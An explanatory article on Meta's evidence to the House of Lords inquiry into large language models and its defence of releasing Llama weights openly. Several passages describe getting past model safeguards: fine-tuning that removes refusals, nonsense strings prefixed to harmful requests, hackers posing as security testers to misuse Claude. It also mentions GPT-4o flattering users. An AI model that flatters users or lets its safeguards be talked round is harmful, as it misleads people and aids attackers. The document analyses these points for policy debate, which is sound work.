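# Meta's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry into large language models, and its defence of open release

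## The inquiry and what it means to release a model openly

In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, opened an inquiry into large language models. These AI systems learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer code. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, sent the committee written evidence (LLM0093). On 14 November 2023 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, answered the members' questions at Westminster. In both the written evidence and the hearing, Meta defended its practice of letting outsiders download its Llama models.

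A select committee is a small group of members whom the House appoints to investigate a subject and report back. This one covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. It had 13 members at the time of its report, with the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston in the chair. An inquiry starts with a published list of questions, and anyone may send in a paper in response. The committee publishes these papers online as written evidence. It also takes oral evidence by questioning witnesses in person, usually in public and on a webcast, and Parliament publishes the transcripts. The committee then writes a report with conclusions and recommendations.

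Ministers reply to the recommendations but need not follow them. After the government replied to this report, Stowell wrote to the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, to complain of too little support for copyright holders and for competition, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*. The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that the motion asked the House only to take note of the report, which does not commit anyone to act on it.

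### The course of the inquiry

The committee wanted to know how large language models would develop over the next three years and what the UK should do about it. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023) reprinted the committee's questions on 10 July, including one that bore directly on Meta: "What are the implications of open-source models proliferating?" It came under a broader question about whether existing government policy dealt adequately with large language models or whether they needed their own rules.

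The committee stopped accepting written evidence on 5 September and held hearings from September to the end of November. Its inquiry page, *Large language models*, lists the later hearings. On 8 November, the committee held a session on open and closed models with Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share models. Meta and Microsoft appeared together on 14 November, and the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, appeared last, on 28 November. The committee heard 41 witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. The committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024.

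Government policy was also changing. The AI White Paper of March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators, who were to take account of five non-statutory principles such as safety and fairness. In April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British capability in large general-purpose models. In September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its role in evaluating risk. "Frontier" means general-purpose models at or beyond the most advanced capabilities of their time, though witnesses disputed where that line lies. On 1 and 2 November the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where it confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Sherman told the committee that the summit was "just two weeks ago" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). By then, several witnesses had warned of regulatory capture, in which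 rules or regulators come to serve a select group of commercial interests instead of the public.

### From a model kept in-house to weights anyone can download

In practice, a finished language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After this has been repeated over an enormous amount of text, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

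Making the file is expensive, but copying it costs little. The committee cited indicative costs of $40 million to $100 million just to rent the computing power for training one model. Adapting a finished model to a purpose costs far less. Developers do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned one of Meta's models to produce their own, Alpaca 7B, for less than $600. Bean, Kirk and colleagues, six researchers at or linked to the Oxford Internet Institute, described its performance as qualitatively similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in their *written evidence (LLM0074)* to the inquiry. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse certain requests is itself a product of training and is stored in the weights.

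How much of this an outsider can do depends on how the developer releases the model. The committee reproduced a scale of forms of release by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who was also a witness. The table below takes its examples from her scale and shows what each form of release gives an outsider.

| Form of release | Examples on the scale | What an outsider can inspect | What an outsider can change | What an outsider can keep |
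|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house only | Google's PaLM, Meta's Make-A-Video | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Nothing | Nothing |
| Use through a website or programming interface | Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT-3 | The model's answers to the outsider's own inputs | The inputs, and any settings or fine-tuning service the developer offers | The answers, but not the model |
| Downloadable weights | Meta's OPT | The weights, and the model's internal workings as it runs | The weights themselves, by fine-tuning | A complete working copy |
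| Weights together with training data and code | BLOOM, GPT-J | How the developers made the model as well | Any stage of the process, given enough computing power | The copy and the means of making another |

Solaiman's scale also includes staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Meta has models at both ends of the scale, a video generator that it did not release and a language model that it let others download.

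A programming interface is a connection through which another company's software sends text to the model and gets an answer back. The model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can see what customers ask, refuse some requests, repair a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model altogether. A model offered this way is closed, even if millions of people use it. Open release means publishing the weights for others to download, after which the developer has none of these powers over the copies. It can publish a better version but cannot make anyone adopt it. However, outsiders can test the model in ways its maker did not think of or did not allow. Solaiman's scale puts "high risk control" and "low auditability" at the closed end and the reverse at the open end.

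Alpaca's makers took down its public demonstration after a week because of the model's invented answers and the cost of hosting it. They could do so because they controlled the service it ran on, but by then nobody could have withdrawn the Meta model on which Alpaca was built.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta had released two generations of the model before the committee's deadline. It announced the first, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and Meta had trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described Meta as "publicly releasing" the model, but the licence covered only noncommercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could have the weights.

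This arrangement lasted about a week. Someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers and has no central store to shut down. CyberScoop found a request on Meta's code repository asking the company to add the torrent link there. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak. The leak bears on what Meta later told the committee because it showed that vetted access to weights depends on every recipient keeping the file private.

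Llama 2 followed on 18 July, eight days after news of the inquiry, and this time Meta published the weights deliberately. It came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each with a version fine-tuned for conversation. Meta also trained a 34-billion version but held it back. According to ITPro's *Meta's Llama 2 is the 'first' free ChatGPT competitor*, the largest model roughly matched GPT-3.5 on Meta's own comparisons, except in mathematics, and fell short of GPT-4. So the model at the centre of Meta's evidence was strong, but not the most capable of its day. Microsoft and Amazon offered it through their cloud services, and Hugging Face carried it too.

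Anyone who accepted Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* could use, copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying, for research or for business. The package included the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model. The conditions were these:

- Users could not employ Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.
- Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion.
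- A user who sued Meta, claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringed the user's own intellectual property, lost the licence on the day of filing.
- Users took the model "as is", bore the risks of using it, and had to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use.
- Users had to comply with a separate acceptable use policy, and Meta could end the licence of anyone in breach, who then had to delete the model.

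The 700-million clause attracted the most comment. It applied only to companies that had more than 700 million users in June 2023, so a start-up that passed that number in 2025 would not have triggered it. OpenUK (2023), a not-for-profit body for the UK's open technology sector, mistakenly described it as a cap at which a growing product would have to go back to Meta. OpenUK also calculated that 700 million people was about 13.5 per cent of all internet users. The clause was aimed at companies that were already giants, and it affected almost no British businesses. Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals, and mentioned TikTok's owner ByteDance.

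Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits a long list of purposes, including terrorism, child exploitation, malicious code, fraud, disinformation, military uses, weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. Users must tell their own customers about any known dangers of the systems they build. Meta gave an email address for reporting violations.

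Usage rules are hard to enforce once a model is released openly. A company that offers its model through a programming interface can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Someone running Llama 2 on a private computer does not have to send anything back to Meta, so the company has to learn of a breach from somebody else and then rely on a contract under Californian law. A person planning a terrorist attack is unlikely to delete the model because the licence has ended. Closed developers also disclosed little about enforcement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from the Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that only three of the ten leading developers whose policies researchers catalogued in 2023 explained how they enforced them.

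### "Open source" or "open access"

Meta called Llama 2 "open source", and many people who work on open-source software objected. The term has a settled meaning in that field, where a program is open source if its licence meets the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Initiative found that the commercial restriction on some users breached point 5 of the definition, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and that the acceptable use policy breached point 6, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. The Initiative argued against banning particular uses because nobody can know in advance which will turn out to be valuable. It pointed out that Meta's policy covered controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a language model might do a good deal of good.

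OpenUK agreed about the licence but still supported the release. OpenUK's *written evidence (LLM0115)* (2024) classed Llama 2 as "open innovation", meaning code that people can obtain but whose licence falls short of the open source definition, and therefore as proprietary. It contrasted Llama 2 with Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates whose Apache 2.0 licence has no commercial restrictions. OpenUK had partnered with Meta on the launch, and its evidence was too favourable to Meta on one point. It told the committee that Meta's website did not claim Llama 2 was open source, but Meta (2023) had introduced the model on 18 July as "the next generation of our open source large language model".

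Bean and colleagues raised a different objection, which a more generous licence would not resolve. Anyone can inspect, use or modify open-source software because they have its source code. Weights are produced by training, and companies usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Bean and colleagues noted that Meta gave only an opaque description of Llama 2's training data. Outsiders could run and alter the model but could not check what had gone into it. Bean and colleagues suggested "open access" as a more suitable term until the field agreed on a definition.

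OpenUK expected the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, to make an exception for "free and open source" software, so a company might gain lighter legal duties by calling its model open source. It also warned that blurring the definition served the commercial interests of the companies concerned. The dispute continued after the inquiry. A year after its first statement, the Open Source Initiative objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the licences for Llama 3 kept the old restrictions and that newer ones excluded people in the European Union.

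The committee did not rule on any of this. It noted that the term "open source" was still contested and said it would use "open access" instead, citing the Oxford researchers' definition. This avoided endorsing Meta's description of its product, but it also grouped Llama 2 with models like BLOOM, whose makers had disclosed much more. Sherman used "open source" throughout his answer on the subject, though he was defending the publication of weights on Meta's terms.

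## Meta's case for open release

The text of Meta's written evidence, LLM0093, was not available, so this account of Meta's reasons relies on Sherman's answers at the hearing, where he sat beside Owen Larter, a public policy director at Microsoft. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report cites the written evidence for two general statements, but neither is an argument for publishing weights. One is that the UK has good domestic and foreign policy reasons to support responsible innovation, for which the report also cites five other submissions, including Google's and Microsoft's. The other is that developers are releasing and adapting more capable open models ever faster.

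### What Sherman argued

The Bishop of Leeds asked whether open or closed models offered the better balance between innovation and risk. Sherman began his answer with access, according to the transcript of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Building a large language model takes a large data centre and a great deal of money, so very few companies can do it. If all of them kept their weights private, every other business and university would depend on what those few chose to offer. A firm that downloads a finished model pays only to adapt and run it, not to train it, and no supplier can later raise the price or withdraw the model.

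He had earlier described someone running an Instagram shop from a flat in London, who can reach customers worldwide but has to answer all their questions alone. A language model could do the work for which a bigger company hires a team. This is a good example of how language models can help a small business, but it is weaker support for open release, since the shopkeeper could just as well pay for a closed model. Access to weights matters more to a start-up that wants to build the customer-service tool, and to a researcher who wants to test the model under conditions its developer never tried.

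Sherman also argued that the technology improves faster when many people work on it than when a few companies do. He cited the first LLaMA, which he said had needed very significant computing capacity and now ran on a laptop: "That is not something we did, that is something that the community did".

Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory, more than many laptops have free. Rounding each weight to one of 16 values reduces it to half a byte. This makes the answers slightly worse but shrinks the model to about 3.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit. Georgi Gerganov, an independent developer, released the best-known program for running LLaMA this way, llama.cpp, in March 2023.

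Sherman told the committee that "open sourcing" LLaMA had made this possible, which is only partly right. Only the code for running the model had an open-source licence, as the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki records, and Meta was still vetting applicants for the weights. Gerganov's program appeared about a week after the weights leaked, and far fewer people could have used it without the leak. The example supports Sherman's claim that outsiders can improve a model quickly, but it is poor evidence in favour of Meta's release policy at the time.

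Other outsiders misused the leaked model just as quickly. The committee's report cites an account of 4chan users who turned it into chatbots that spread hate speech within two weeks, and who evaded demands to remove them. They relied on the same freedom to alter the weights that allowed others to shrink the model.

On security, Sherman pointed to the software that runs the internet, which he said people consider secure because it is open source. He then described Meta's red teaming of Llama 2, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Meta's staff and outside experts had tested whether it posed risks to privacy and safety, and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. After the release, people with no connection to Meta could attack it too. He did not tell the committee what either group had found. Meta had described its testing in similar terms on 20 October,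 in a policy statement for the Bletchley Park summit that was not evidence to this inquiry. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the statement as covering extensive model evaluations, red teaming and information sharing.

His last argument was that open release improves transparency and accountability, because governments, researchers and other companies can examine an open model and judge for themselves how it works and how it affects society.

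### What Meta gets out of it

Sherman volunteered that the policy was "not only altruistic". When outsiders improve a Llama model, Meta can use what they learn. When the Bishop pressed him on whether profit or the good of society was the main motive, Sherman said Meta could serve both. Better creative tools lead people to make more content to share and then spend more time on Meta's services.

Meta had been just as frank outside the inquiry. When Llama 2 came out in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the release a "win-win situation", according to GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence*. He expected an "army of experts" to keep track of how people used the model. An academic whose reaction the Science Media Centre published called the push for openness "a strategic brain grab designed to compete". The academic added that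 others could compete for talent the same way, and mentioned Vicuna, an open model from a group of universities. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, so the example supports Sherman's point about access.

A commercial motive does not make Meta's arguments wrong, but it helps to explain why the company could afford to give away something so expensive. Meta earns its money from advertising, whereas OpenAI sells access to its models and would be giving away its main product. A good free model also makes it harder for rivals to charge for theirs. The terms of the Llama 2 licence, which kept the largest competitors out, are consistent with this motive. Meta's reasons for open release could therefore weaken if it ever wanted to sell its own models, whatever the benefits to small firms and researchers.

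### The limits he accepted

Sherman said Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source and had sometimes decided against it. The chair, Baroness Stowell, thought both companies now seemed to favour a mixed economy of open and closed models, and asked whether their positions had changed. Sherman said Meta's had not. Its research laboratory had commonly published its work for ten years but had withheld a speech-generation system. He recommended treating release as a continuum instead of a choice between two options.

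He did not name the speech system, but the description fits Voicebox, which can reproduce a human voice. GPB reported that Meta had dropped plans for an open version in June 2023 because it feared that people would use it to deceive. This shows that Meta sometimes decided against open release, but not which language models it would withhold. The main danger of a voice-copying system is obvious from what it does. Language models have a much wider range of uses, most of them harmless, and the harmful ones are harder to list in advance.

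When the Bishop raised the worry that governments have less control over open models, Sherman said he thought much of the debate had been about a general fear of having a model "out there". He wanted people to name each risk, work out how to test for it, and then decide what to do, which might mean a more limited release or none at all. He said science-fiction superintelligence was, by most accounts, still pretty far away, while misinformation and threats to people's safety were closer.

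This is a reasonable way to decide, and it would apply equally to closed models. But it relies heavily on the tests, because a developer cannot reverse a decision to publish weights. Sherman accepted that the main safeguard was to think about these things before release. He did not say what test result would have led Meta to hold back Llama 2, or who outside Meta would have seen it.

### Who answers for what

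Baroness Harding asked who should be liable when something goes wrong, given how many companies may have a hand in one product. Sherman divided the responsibility among three groups:

- The developer of the model should take care over the training data and be clear about what the model can and cannot do.
- The company that puts the model into a product, known as the deployer, should make sure that it suits the purpose. Sherman compared this to existing product liability.
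- The person using the product is responsible for using it sensibly, as with any other technology.

He compared the model itself to the language centre of the brain, which can process and produce language but does no creative work on its own. Another company may decide what to use the model for. He concluded that there was responsibility "at every level of the chain".

Few would disagree with that, but it leaves open how much falls on each, and open release makes the question harder. Earlier in the session Sherman had listed three ways a developer can stop a model from producing false or harmful text: cleaning the training data, training the model further to behave well, and filtering its output. The company behind a closed model can do all three for as long as the service runs. With an open model, filtering is up to the deployer, who can also undo the further training. Meta published a guide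 with LLaMA that explained these measures to deployers, but it had no practical way to make them follow it.

Larter agreed that responsibility should run along the whole chain. In its written evidence, Microsoft went further and argued that developers could not deal with the risks of many later uses because they would hardly see them. Companies further down the chain were uneasy about this. Zoë Webster, who ran data and AI at BT, feared that BT would be accountable for faults in a model when "we have no idea what data it was trained on". John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer made a mistake, such as poor maintenance. He did not think the comparison with language models was exact, but he thought the matter was far too complex to pass liability to users.

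Webster's objection applies to Sherman's own scheme. A deployer can judge whether a model suits a purpose only if the developer has told it enough about the model, and Sherman had made providing that information part of the developer's job. Responsibility is harder to assign when a deployer fine-tunes an open model badly and a member of the public is harmed. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, called the developer's responsibility in such cases a "grey zone". Sherman did not say who should pay for the harm, but the Llama 2 licence already placed that cost on the deployer.

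### Code that people can read and weights that they cannot

Sherman's comparison with open-source software sounds convincing because so much of the internet depends on such software. Programmers can read source code, so an outsider who finds a dangerous line can report it and suggest a better one. The program's maintainers then publish a corrected version, which all users can install. But the system is far from perfect. OpenSSL, a program that protected much of the web's traffic, contained the Heartbleed flaw for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

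Nobody can look for faults in weights by reading them as they would read code. The smallest LLaMA is a list of 7 billion numbers, and no single one of them makes the model refuse to help a fraudster. The committee's report notes that people usually describe the workings of these models as a "black box", because it is not always possible to trace how an input led to an output. Outsiders mostly have to learn about a model by trying it, and having the weights helps them do this. A researcher with the weights can run as many tests as the budget allows without asking permission, look at the model's internal activity while it runs, and find out how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. So this half of Sherman's argument has some force.

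The second half, repairing the faults, is much weaker. A security hole in a program usually endangers the people running it, so they have good reason to install the fix. When a model's safeguards fail, the victim is often someone else, such as the person who receives a fraudulent email. The fraudster benefits from the faulty version and will keep it. Meta can use outsiders' findings to make its next model safer, and honest deployers will probably switch to it, but the old copies will still work.

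Closed models are not secure either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the committee that a user could get past a model's safeguards by putting unintelligible text in front of a harmful question. But a company running a closed model can respond to such a trick for all its users at once. Open release may well improve knowledge of how models fail, but Sherman gave the committee no evidence that it also makes models safer once people have downloaded them.

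### Open weights and undisclosed training data

Transparency is also a difficult argument for open release, as Sherman partly pointed out. He told Stowell that Meta published "system cards" explaining how its AI systems worked, and that a paper describing Llama 2 had accompanied its release. He added that a company could do this whether its model was open or closed. Releasing the weights lets others check such statements about the model's behaviour, but it does not reveal which texts Meta used for training.

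Lord Foster of Bath asked about those texts. He said UK law requires a licence for text and data mining, with some exceptions such as non-commercial work, and asked what Meta was doing to comply. Sherman said he was no expert in copyright and that Meta used broadly available public data. When Foster asked whether Meta was therefore confident that it had used no copyrightable material, Sherman replied that he was "not the right person to address the question of specific data". Foster then asked whether Meta should pay for a licence when it used copyrighted work commercially. Sherman would not give a view on the law, but he was wary of making AI companies strike separate deals with individual rightsholders, or pay for content that had no economic value to them. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright* concluded that both companies appeared to have given little thought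 to intellectual property.

Sherman suggested that website owners could instead use robots.txt, a small file that tells automated programs called crawlers which pages they may collect. It costs almost nothing and works at the scale of the whole web, but it gives the choice to whoever runs the website, who may not be the author of what is on it. A novelist, for example, has no control over the robots.txt file of a site that has posted a pirated copy of the novel. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, said in its written evidence that publishers cannot always tell whether a crawler is collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training, and are reluctant to block one that may be bringing them readers. The Publishers' Licensing Services added that opting out comes too late for models already trained on a work, since they cannot easily unlearn it.

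Meta had already published part of the answer to Foster's question. Its February 2023 paper on LLaMA listed the sources of the training data, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the committee that Books3 contained pirated works and that developers had used it. Meta stopped publishing such a list with Llama 2. It therefore disclosed more about the training data for LLaMA, whose weights it tried to restrict, than for Llama 2, which it released to everybody.

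Foster had begun by saying that nobody could discuss outstanding legal cases. One of those was *Kadrey v. Meta*, which several authors had brought in California in July 2023. Filings later showed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works, to train Llama models. The committee could not have guessed this from Sherman's phrase "public data". In June 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, decided on the evidence before him that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. The decision did not settle what UK law requires.

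A privacy executive may not have known what was in a training set, and the lawsuit gave him a reason to be careful. Still, the exchange shows that publishing weights does little to help an author find out whether Meta has used a particular book. The information company RELX proposed a more direct remedy, requiring developers to keep records of their training data and let rightsholders inspect them. This would work equally well for open and closed models.

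### Meta's position since 2023

In March 2024, separately from its evidence to the Lords, Meta sent a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the US president. Meta (2024) repeated that it was "not dogmatic", although open source was in its "corporate DNA". It acknowledged that any approach to releasing AI involves a trade-off between risk and reward, and said it had published safeguards such as Llama Guard, which checks another model's inputs and outputs, as well as models. Llama Guard partly addresses the problem with responsibility, since small deployers no longer have to build such a filter from nothing, but it does not affect people who prefer not to use one.

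In its submission to the American agency, Meta argued that if developers around the world built on American technology, the United States could embed its innovation and values in AI and benefit for decades. Sherman had not made this argument at Westminster, where he talked about British small businesses and Britain's chance to lead on safety. Both arguments can be true, but a British start-up that builds on Llama gains independence from closed suppliers while relying on an American company for its next model.

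Meta kept publishing model weights for some time, with Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, and kept calling them open source. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* reported that Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, objected to how Meta's website used a Linux Foundation study to present Llama as open source. Brock also repeated OpenUK's warning about what the label could mean under EU law.

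In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source as AI became more powerful. This was more cautious in tone than Sherman's evidence but did not contradict it. Sherman had told the committee in 2023 that Meta would decide case by case, and he made no commitment to publish the weights of later models, which include the Muse models of 2026. He was still in the same post on 25 February 2026, when he appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, again next to a Microsoft executive, for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

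## The points on which other witnesses disagreed

Sherman wanted companies to test a model carefully before release, because they cannot take the weights back afterwards. Other witnesses disagreed with Meta, and with each other, about what happens if testing fails to find a problem, whether the most capable models should need government approval, and who benefits when a company publishes them. Most of these witnesses worked for organisations with a stake in the answers.

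### Can a developer take a model back?

Ian Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee at the inquiry's first hearing, on 12 September 2023, that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch", whereas an open model can spread irreversibly. Hogarth chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and had agreed to sell shares in AI companies to avoid a conflict of interest. He mentioned image generators that people had fine-tuned to produce child sexual abuse material. He also pointed out that scientists who make viruses more dangerous to study them do so in secure laboratories, not in the open.

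Hogarth did not want to ban open release. He complained that closed developers keep their training data secret, that their early success funds their next model and keeps them ahead, and that a government using a closed model might have to send taxpayers' data to a private company. But he thought supporters of openness should stop presenting it as a cure for everything.

Two months later the Bishop of Leeds read the "off switch" remark to Sherman, who accepted that open release brought "additional challenges" and said again that care was needed before release. Stowell then asked whether Meta could recall a model found to be unsafe, as a manufacturer recalls a faulty product. Sherman said it depended on the technology and how people were using it. He talked about thinking ahead, Meta's guide for deployers, fine-tuning, filters, licences and acceptable use policies, all of which may reduce the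 harm an unsafe model does without recalling it.

A company's options for dealing with an unsafe model depend mostly on whose machines it runs on. PC Gamer reported that Sherman had not answered directly and that Larter had not responded at all. This is a little unfair to Larter, who let Stowell move on because she was short of time and had asked him to speak only if he had something exciting and different to add.

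Suppose a researcher discovers that adding a string of nonsense to a request makes a model write working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can block the string within hours. It can search its records for customers who have used it, close their accounts and tell the police. It can also move everyone to an older model while it retrains the faulty one, without customers having to do anything. Attackers will still try variations on the string, and any ransomware they have already obtained will still work.

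The developer of a downloaded model can delete the file from its own website and ask other sites to do the same. Irene Solaiman told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Hugging Face could take weights down from its platform. Removing the files makes new copies harder to find but does not affect existing ones. The developer can also publish a warning and a corrected version, which cloud companies will probably install. A small firm running the old version may never hear about it, and a ransomware gang has no reason to update. Other criminals may even learn from the warning what to try. The one advantage of a downloaded model is that a competent deployer can add a filter straight away, while the customers of a closed model have to wait for its developer to act.

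Developers have since tried both kinds of withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. It restored the old version within days. In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model from its page on Hugging Face. Other people had copies, and one was soon back on the site.

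A company that keeps its model closed can cut off people who misuse it, but only once it notices the misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its closed model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They had got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. Because the model was closed, Anthropic had records to investigate and could close the hackers' accounts, but by then they had broken into a few of the targets.

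Other researchers have tried to make recall less necessary. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Fine-tuning can usually bring back what a model has merely learned to refuse, but these models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. This result supports Sherman's emphasis on care before release better than anything he told the committee. However, filtering works best for knowledge that honest users can do without. It is less suited to abilities such as finding security flaws, which are useful to both a hospital's IT staff and a thief.

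### A licence or an audit?

Larter told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that existing laws and regulators could deal with most uses of AI. For frontier models more capable than those of 2023, he wanted a licensing regime, under which developers would need government permission before building or releasing certain models. A developer would have to show that it had tested the model thoroughly, dealt with the risks it found and protected the weights from theft, and would have to share information with governments. Companies running the supercomputers that train these models would also need licences, with strict security.

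The argument for licensing is that it lets a government act before any harm occurs. Larter was thinking of models that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, where a fine afterwards would do little good. Licensing the computing centres is also practical, since a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than a file. But Microsoft would have found the rules easier to comply with than most companies would. It ran such centres, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sold access to OpenAI's models. Larter also said it would probably not be appropriate to release the riskiest models openly, a restriction that would have removed some competition from free models.

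Sherman agreed that greater risks called for stronger protections, but he questioned the licence. He said that companies the size of Microsoft or Meta could cope with advance approval but smaller ones could not afford the overheads, so licensing would limit competition. He preferred an approach he had seen in European proposals, in which a developer would assess its model against agreed standards before release, take on further duties if the model crossed a threshold, and keep a record of what it had done. The developer would not have to ask permission, but a regulator could "come behind" and check the work.

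Baroness Harding, a former chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk, compared this with company accounts. The government does not approve every annual report, but companies must show in a standard way that their figures are accurate. Sherman said that was exactly right.

The comparison is helpful, but it also shows that Sherman's proposal lacked an independent audit. The law makes a large company hire an independent auditor, whereas he described developers assessing their own models, with a regulator looking at the results later. Hogarth had already told the committee that it was untenable to leave AI companies "marking their own homework". A company can also correct a mistake in last year's accounts, but if a regulator finds a mistake in the assessment of an open model a month after release, the model is already on other people's computers, even if the regulator punishes the developer.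 Sherman's scheme therefore suits closed models better than the open ones he was defending.

How much a licence would hurt small firms depends on where the threshold is set. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million. A company that can spend that much on a model can afford to test it and complete the paperwork. Under Larter's plan, a start-up fine-tuning Llama 2 would not have needed a licence unless the law treated its version as a new frontier model.

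But Sherman said that nobody could agree on what a frontier model was, and a badly chosen threshold could catch many more developers as costs fall. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Moez Draief, managing director of Mozilla.ai, a start-up founded by the organisation behind the Firefox browser to build open AI tools, was worried about testing as well as licensing. He said that if tests became too onerous, only companies with enough money to pass them would remain.

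John McDermid was more optimistic. He pointed to NCAP crash tests, which give cars published safety ratings that manufacturers compete to improve, and thought independent tests of language models could encourage similar competition. He chaired Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing safety-critical software, so he was not disinterested either. His idea would supply the auditor that Sherman's plan lacks, but it would not settle what to do about a model that fails after release.

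European and Californian law has since come closer to Sherman's position than to Larter's. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need a licence. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans. It reserves the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which partly addresses Sherman's concern about small firms.

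Meta has been less enthusiastic about the European rules than Sherman's evidence might suggest. In July 2025, outside the inquiry, it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on complying with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Microsoft and Google signed it. Meta still has to obey the Act, and a company can support assessments in principle while objecting to a particular version. Even so, the dispute shows that most of the difficulty lay in agreeing on the standards, which Sherman had presented to Harding as a next step.

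### Who benefits from open models?

On 8 November, Harding asked the witnesses how far the arguments on both sides reflected commercial self-interest. Solaiman answered that regulators should always be somewhat sceptical of people from industry, including herself. The witnesses' answers are easier to judge with each one's business in mind.

Brooks made the fullest case that open models help competition. He said that twenty years of the digital economy had left one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers, and that AI could become as concentrated. Open models let smaller companies build on work they could never have paid for. Stability AI had fine-tuned Llama 2 within days of its release, and its version was for a time the best-performing open model in the world, downloaded about 300,000 times in a month. A business could also run such a model itself instead of sending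 its data abroad. Stability AI published its own models and built on Meta's, so it had good reason to want this to remain legal and cheap. But Brooks accepted some of Hogarth's concerns. He said that responsibility becomes less clear when several companies work on one model, and he expected governments to require tests of the most powerful models before release.

Draief thought Britain had particular reason to favour openness because it had no technology giants of its own. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning tools by French and American academics, which many British businesses and government agencies use. The example shows that a country can benefit from open software it did not make. It is weaker evidence about the dangers of open language models, because scikit-learn sorts data and makes predictions but cannot write a phishing email.

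Hugging Face's business is hosting other people's models, but its *written evidence (LLM0019)* described drawbacks to each approach to release. The developer of a closed model may lack outside expertise on its risks. A model behind a programming interface can still produce disinformation, although its developer can learn from users. A fully open model allows wider research but is easier to misuse. Hugging Face concluded that research on safeguards had to continue alongside model development, however companies released their models.

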